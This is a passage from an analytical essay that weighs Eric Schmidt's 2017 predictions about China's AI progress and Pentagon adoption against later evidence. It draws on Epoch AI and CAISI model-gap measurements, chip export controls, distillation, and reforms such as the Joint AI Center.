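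The defence press reported a private remark that is hard to reconcile with what Schmidt said in public. At a lunch in June 2017, according to three people familiar with it, Schmidt told Mattis that Google's lead over China in AI had shrunk from five years to six months. "Mr. Secretary, they're at your heels," he said. Less than five months later, he told the CNAS audience that he assumed the American lead would continue for another five years. Both statements could be true if he expected the remaining six-month lead to shrink very slowly, but he gave a much more urgent account to Mattis, who oversaw the Pentagon's budget.

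Project Maven is a less clear case. In 2016 Schmidt visited a drone base in Nevada and watched dozens of people monitoring video. A little more than a year later, around the time he praised Maven on stage, Google won a $17 million subcontract to help with it. A person close to the board told Bandler and colleagues that Schmidt had not known of Google's involvement. Google also withdrew from bidding for the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract after employees protested its work on Maven.

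By 2019 Schmidt was on the board of Rebellion Defense, a start-up seeking military AI contracts, whose founder had led the Pentagon's cloud project. At CNAS Schmidt had predicted that new companies whose values were closer to the military's would do this kind of work, and his promise about Alphabet did not cover those companies.

Vanian (2020), in *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*, wrote that politicians and Schmidt, who had invested in AI start-ups and held a lot of Alphabet stock, appeared to be stoking fears about China to create urgency about AI funding. Schmidt argued that research without an immediate payoff cost more than philanthropists or any one company could provide. That argument can be sound whatever he owns, but his investments are a good reason to check his account of the Chinese threat against those of people with less at stake,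 such as Ding.

Quartz later reported that Schmidt also had a financial link to Chinese AI companies, citing the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group. It found that in 2019 his private foundation put $17 million into a fund that channelled money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity group with AI companies in its portfolio. At the time, he chaired a national commission that warned about China's AI. His policy organisation declined to comment. The investment makes it harder to argue that he exaggerated China's strength purely for gain, since an investor in Chinese AI presumably expects it to do well, but it gave him another financial interest in the subject.

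In December 2022 Responsible Statecraft (2022) criticised The Atlantic for publishing an article by Schmidt and Work on military AI without disclosing a potential conflict involving Schmidt's venture capital firm. That month Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Pentagon about press reports that Schmidt had used his advisory posts to further his own finances. According to her office's *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO's Conflicts of Interest* (2022), ethics laws prohibit advisory board members from participating personally and substantially in matters relating to their financial interests. That standard is stricter than the one Schmidt set himself on stage in 2017, when the only thing he ruled out was suggesting Alphabet's products.

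## Did China overtake the United States by 2025, and did the Pentagon speed up?

Much of the evidence on Schmidt's warnings from the past nine years comes from people with less money at stake. China had not caught up with the United States in AI by late 2022, or overtaken it by the end of 2025. It did lead in some technologies by 2025, which was its government's goal. The Pentagon created new AI organisations and found quicker ways to buy some software, but Schmidt still told the Senate in 2021 that it moved too slowly.

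Most of the evidence on China concerns large language models, the general-purpose systems that write text and computer code. The 2017 discussion was about image recognition and games, not language models, which have since become the usual measure of a country's position in AI.

### The gap between the best models

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. By that measure, it found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

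This counts against both the headlines and Schmidt's forecast. The five years he gave ended in late 2022, just before these figures begin, and China did not catch up at any point in the next three years. He was right that the American lead would last five years, and he hedged his forecast of parity with "possibly", but he expected China to catch up sooner than it did.

The gap was still clear at the end of 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, scored 154. Two of the strongest Chinese models of the year, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, scored about 145, slightly below a model OpenAI had released in April. Epoch AI compares a gap of eight points to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

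The race looks much closer on a popular measure. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026). The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The percentage is hard to interpret because Arena's rating scale has no natural zero. People can also prefer the answers of a model that can't do the hardest tasks.

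In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, on such tasks. CAISI used models' results on 16 sets of questions to estimate how capable each model was and how hard each question was. CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the American frontier. On a question that GPT-5.5 had an even chance of getting right, DeepSeek's model would have about a 7 percent chance.

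The measured gap depended on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics competitions, but it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 percent on a private software test that required models to rewrite programs in another language. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, which makes its result more convincing, but it is part of a government with an interest in the answer. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), DeepSeek itself conceded a lag of three to six months, so the two sides agreed that the United States was ahead but disagreed about how far.

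The best case for parity came in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the leading American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at building the visible parts of websites. It trailed only those two on a broader set of tests, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The same article cited "China has caught up in frontier AI", a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute. Bloomberg Intelligence had already put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

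Kimi K3 did less well on other tests. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI had it attack a simulated company network, a task with 32 steps. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. That result covers only hacking. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend, which suggests that Kimi K3 was a strong model that arrived about when expected.

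The American companies soon released stronger models too. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, topped Epoch's index with 166 points, ahead of two other American models. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

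### Where China leads

China came much closer to its plan's actual goal for 2025, world-leading levels in "some technologies and applications", than to Schmidt's version of that goal. Rogelberg (2026) reported from the Stanford index that China was ahead in AI patents, publications and the installation of industrial robots. The United States was ahead in private investment and had produced 50 notable models to China's 30. Patents and papers are weak evidence of leadership, since a country can produce many of both without having the best technology. Robot installations are better evidence because factories have to find the robots useful.

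China's clearest lead is in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. In October 2025 the American investor Anjney Midha said China was dominating this field, as reported in Nolan's *Open-source AI is ‘China’s game right now’* (2025). Chinese models made up about 41 percent of downloads over the past year from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026).

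Downloads vary a lot from model to model, however. Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model CAISI had tested when it came out, but CAISI found that people downloaded it less than a twentieth as often in its first month as they had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. The leading American companies also keep their best models closed, so China's lead is in a field where its strongest rivals only partly compete.

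Huxiu's analysis helps explain why people can look at the same models and disagree about who is ahead. Huxiu judged Chinese models close to Western ones in short tasks and Chinese-language conversation, but much less reliable when they had to work for hours, use many tools and keep track of what they had done. It expected China to need another one to two years to catch up in complex programming work of that kind.

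The goal was fairly easy because, according to the plan, China already led in some technologies in 2017. The plan also called for major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, but counts of papers and robots cannot show whether China achieved them.

### Chip controls and distillation

Schmidt made his forecast before the United States tried to stop China from buying the best AI chips. Washington imposed broad controls in October 2022, almost exactly when he had expected the two countries to reach parity. The gap was therefore measured with these controls in place, and nobody can observe how far Chinese companies would have got without them.

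The controls have probably made a difference, since China still has much less computing power at its largest sites. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares two sites rather than two countries, but it fits the weakness in high-end chips that the Chinese plan described in 2017.

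Chinese companies have got around the controls by obtaining restricted Nvidia chips through smuggling networks, according to Axios, and by renting computing power in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The rule is too recent to have affected any of the models discussed here.

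The controls may have helped the United States to stay ahead at the frontier while also encouraging China's lead in open-weight models, the field where China is now strongest. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that Chinese companies responded to the controls by concentrating on cheaper, "good enough" open models.

Distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, also complicates the comparison. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of using millions of exchanges with American models to distill them. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to distilling GPT-6 Astra. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) reported that Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique,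 and that people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one of several reasons for their progress.

A distilled model is still capable, so it counts in full as evidence of what China can do today. It is weaker evidence that China could take the lead, because a company that learns from its rival's latest model needs the rival to build that model first.

### Schmidt's later estimates

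Schmidt has changed his mind several times about the gap between the United States and China. In February 2021, when he chaired the National Security Commission on AI, a temporary federal advisory body, he told the Senate that China was already a peer in some areas. Schmidt (2021), in *Emerging Technologies and Defense*, added that it could surpass the United States "within the next decade". That meant by about 2031, six years later than the 2025 date people remember him for.

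In October 2023, Schmidt told a Harvard audience that the United States was ahead of China in AI. When he returned in November 2024, he said it was behind, according to Mao and Patel in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development*. He credited China's subsidies and electricity supply, and said Chinese firms had managed to assemble enough chips. He was more careful in a Bloomberg interview, apparently from around the same time. He had thought China was two to two and a half years behind, but new Chinese models had persuaded him that it had "caught up" or was "very close behind", according to CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*.

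Schmidt was right to revise the older estimate, but the claim that America was behind does not fit Epoch's figures, in which Chinese models were always at least four months behind. By September 2025 he was again describing an American defeat as a risk rather than a fact. Benzinga's *US Could Lose AI Race To China, Warns Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2025) reported that he thought the chip controls had slowed China's work on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), but that Chinese companies were very good at putting AI to practical use.

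According to the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, Schmidt said at a conference in San Francisco on 22 October 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese AI was about six months, down from one to two years a year or two earlier. He also predicted that most countries would end up using Chinese models, and said that China was not America's enemy. The newspaper's report, *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026), is a short Chinese-language text accompanying a video.

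A clip of Schmidt making a similar remark had spread on Chinese social media in June 2026. In it, he says that he used to think the gap was one to two years, but that new analysis put it at less than six months, which in his world amounted to "nanoseconds". ITHome's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026) dated the clip to May 2026 and placed it at the second AI+ Expo, an event run by Schmidt's policy organisation in Washington. But *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war* (Goldman, 2025) shows that the second Expo took place in June 2025. Goldman also heard him describe a hypothetical rival about six months behind, so the clip is probably a year older than ITHome thought.

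If so, Schmidt's own estimates hardly changed between June 2025 and October 2026, although China Daily presented the second as a sharp narrowing of the gap. He reportedly gave Mattis the same six-month figure over lunch in June 2017. His recent estimate is close to what Epoch and CAISI measured, but his estimates taken together are a poor guide to how fast China was gaining.

He also changed his mind about export controls. In 2017 he had doubted they would work. By 2021 he wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. In the clip he says he and others in government had tried very hard to keep AI chips out of China. At Harvard he said the hardware restrictions had "worked for a while".

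### The Pentagon after the talk

Five months after the CNAS event, Schmidt told Congress that the Pentagon did not have an innovation problem but "an innovation adoption problem". As an example of how to fix it, he cited a contracting method developed by the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, a Pentagon office that worked with technology companies. The method let the office award contracts in days and weeks rather than months and years. The office described what the military needed to be able to do and let companies propose solutions, instead of writing a detailed specification first.

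He also blamed the way Congress funds the military. Money comes in separate categories, called "colors of money", and moving it between them can take years. This system works for an aircraft carrier, which the Navy designs, then builds, then maintains. Software developers do all three at once, so a team may need to switch categories within weeks. Schmidt had not mentioned this problem on stage, and the Pentagon could not solve it alone.

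By July 2018 the Pentagon had announced a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to Ferdinando (2018), in *'Exciting, Crucial' Time in Artificial intelligence Development, Official Tells Innovation Board*. Such a center had been one of the main recommendations of Schmidt's board. Its purposes included putting the technology to practical use and recruiting talented people. The board's executive director said agencies were also making progress in areas such as data, computing power and procurement, and Schmidt said he "cannot be prouder".

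The centre came after the CNAS talk, but Carter had already accepted the idea in 2016. Schmidt's board deserves some of the credit. The talk may have helped to keep up the pressure, but the timing alone is not evidence that it did.

Project Maven met opposition from Google employees, who signed an open letter saying that the company "should not be in the business of war". Schmidt had partly foreseen this when he said that technology companies were wary of military work.

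Google defended the work in April 2018 as a way to save lives and spare people tedious tasks. Less than two months later, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that the company would not renew the contract (Harshaw 2018, *Relax, Google, the Robot Army Isn't Here Yet*). Pichai also ruled out AI for weapons but said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

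Schmidt's prediction that new companies would take on this kind of work has held up well. By June 2025 defence start-ups from Silicon Valley were winning large government contracts, according to Goldman, and several exhibited at his Expo. He told the audience there that he wanted some of the government's money to go to companies building military drones. By then he was promoting the industry he had predicted, so his efforts played some part in its growth.

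The commission Schmidt chaired from 2018 to 2021 has the best-documented influence on policy. According to his Senate testimony, Congress acted on one of its recommendations by setting up a task force to plan a national AI research resource, which would give university researchers cheaper access to computing power and data. He had made a similar request at CNAS, for more public money for basic research. The commission also wanted a White House council, chaired by the vice president, to lead a national technology strategy. Schmidt had said in 2017 that the country had no AI strategy, and more than three years later he was still asking for a comprehensive one.

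His complaint about the Pentagon had not changed much either. In February 2021 he told the Senate that software was still "an afterthought" and that the department kept procurement separate from design. Its innovation offices had delivered results, but he thought they lacked money and coordination. He feared that at its current pace the military would not be ready to fight as it planned to in 2030 or 2035. This was his judgement rather than a measurement of delivery times, and he had an interest in the Pentagon buying more commercial technology. But he had led the board that recommended many of the reforms, so he also had a reason to say they were working.
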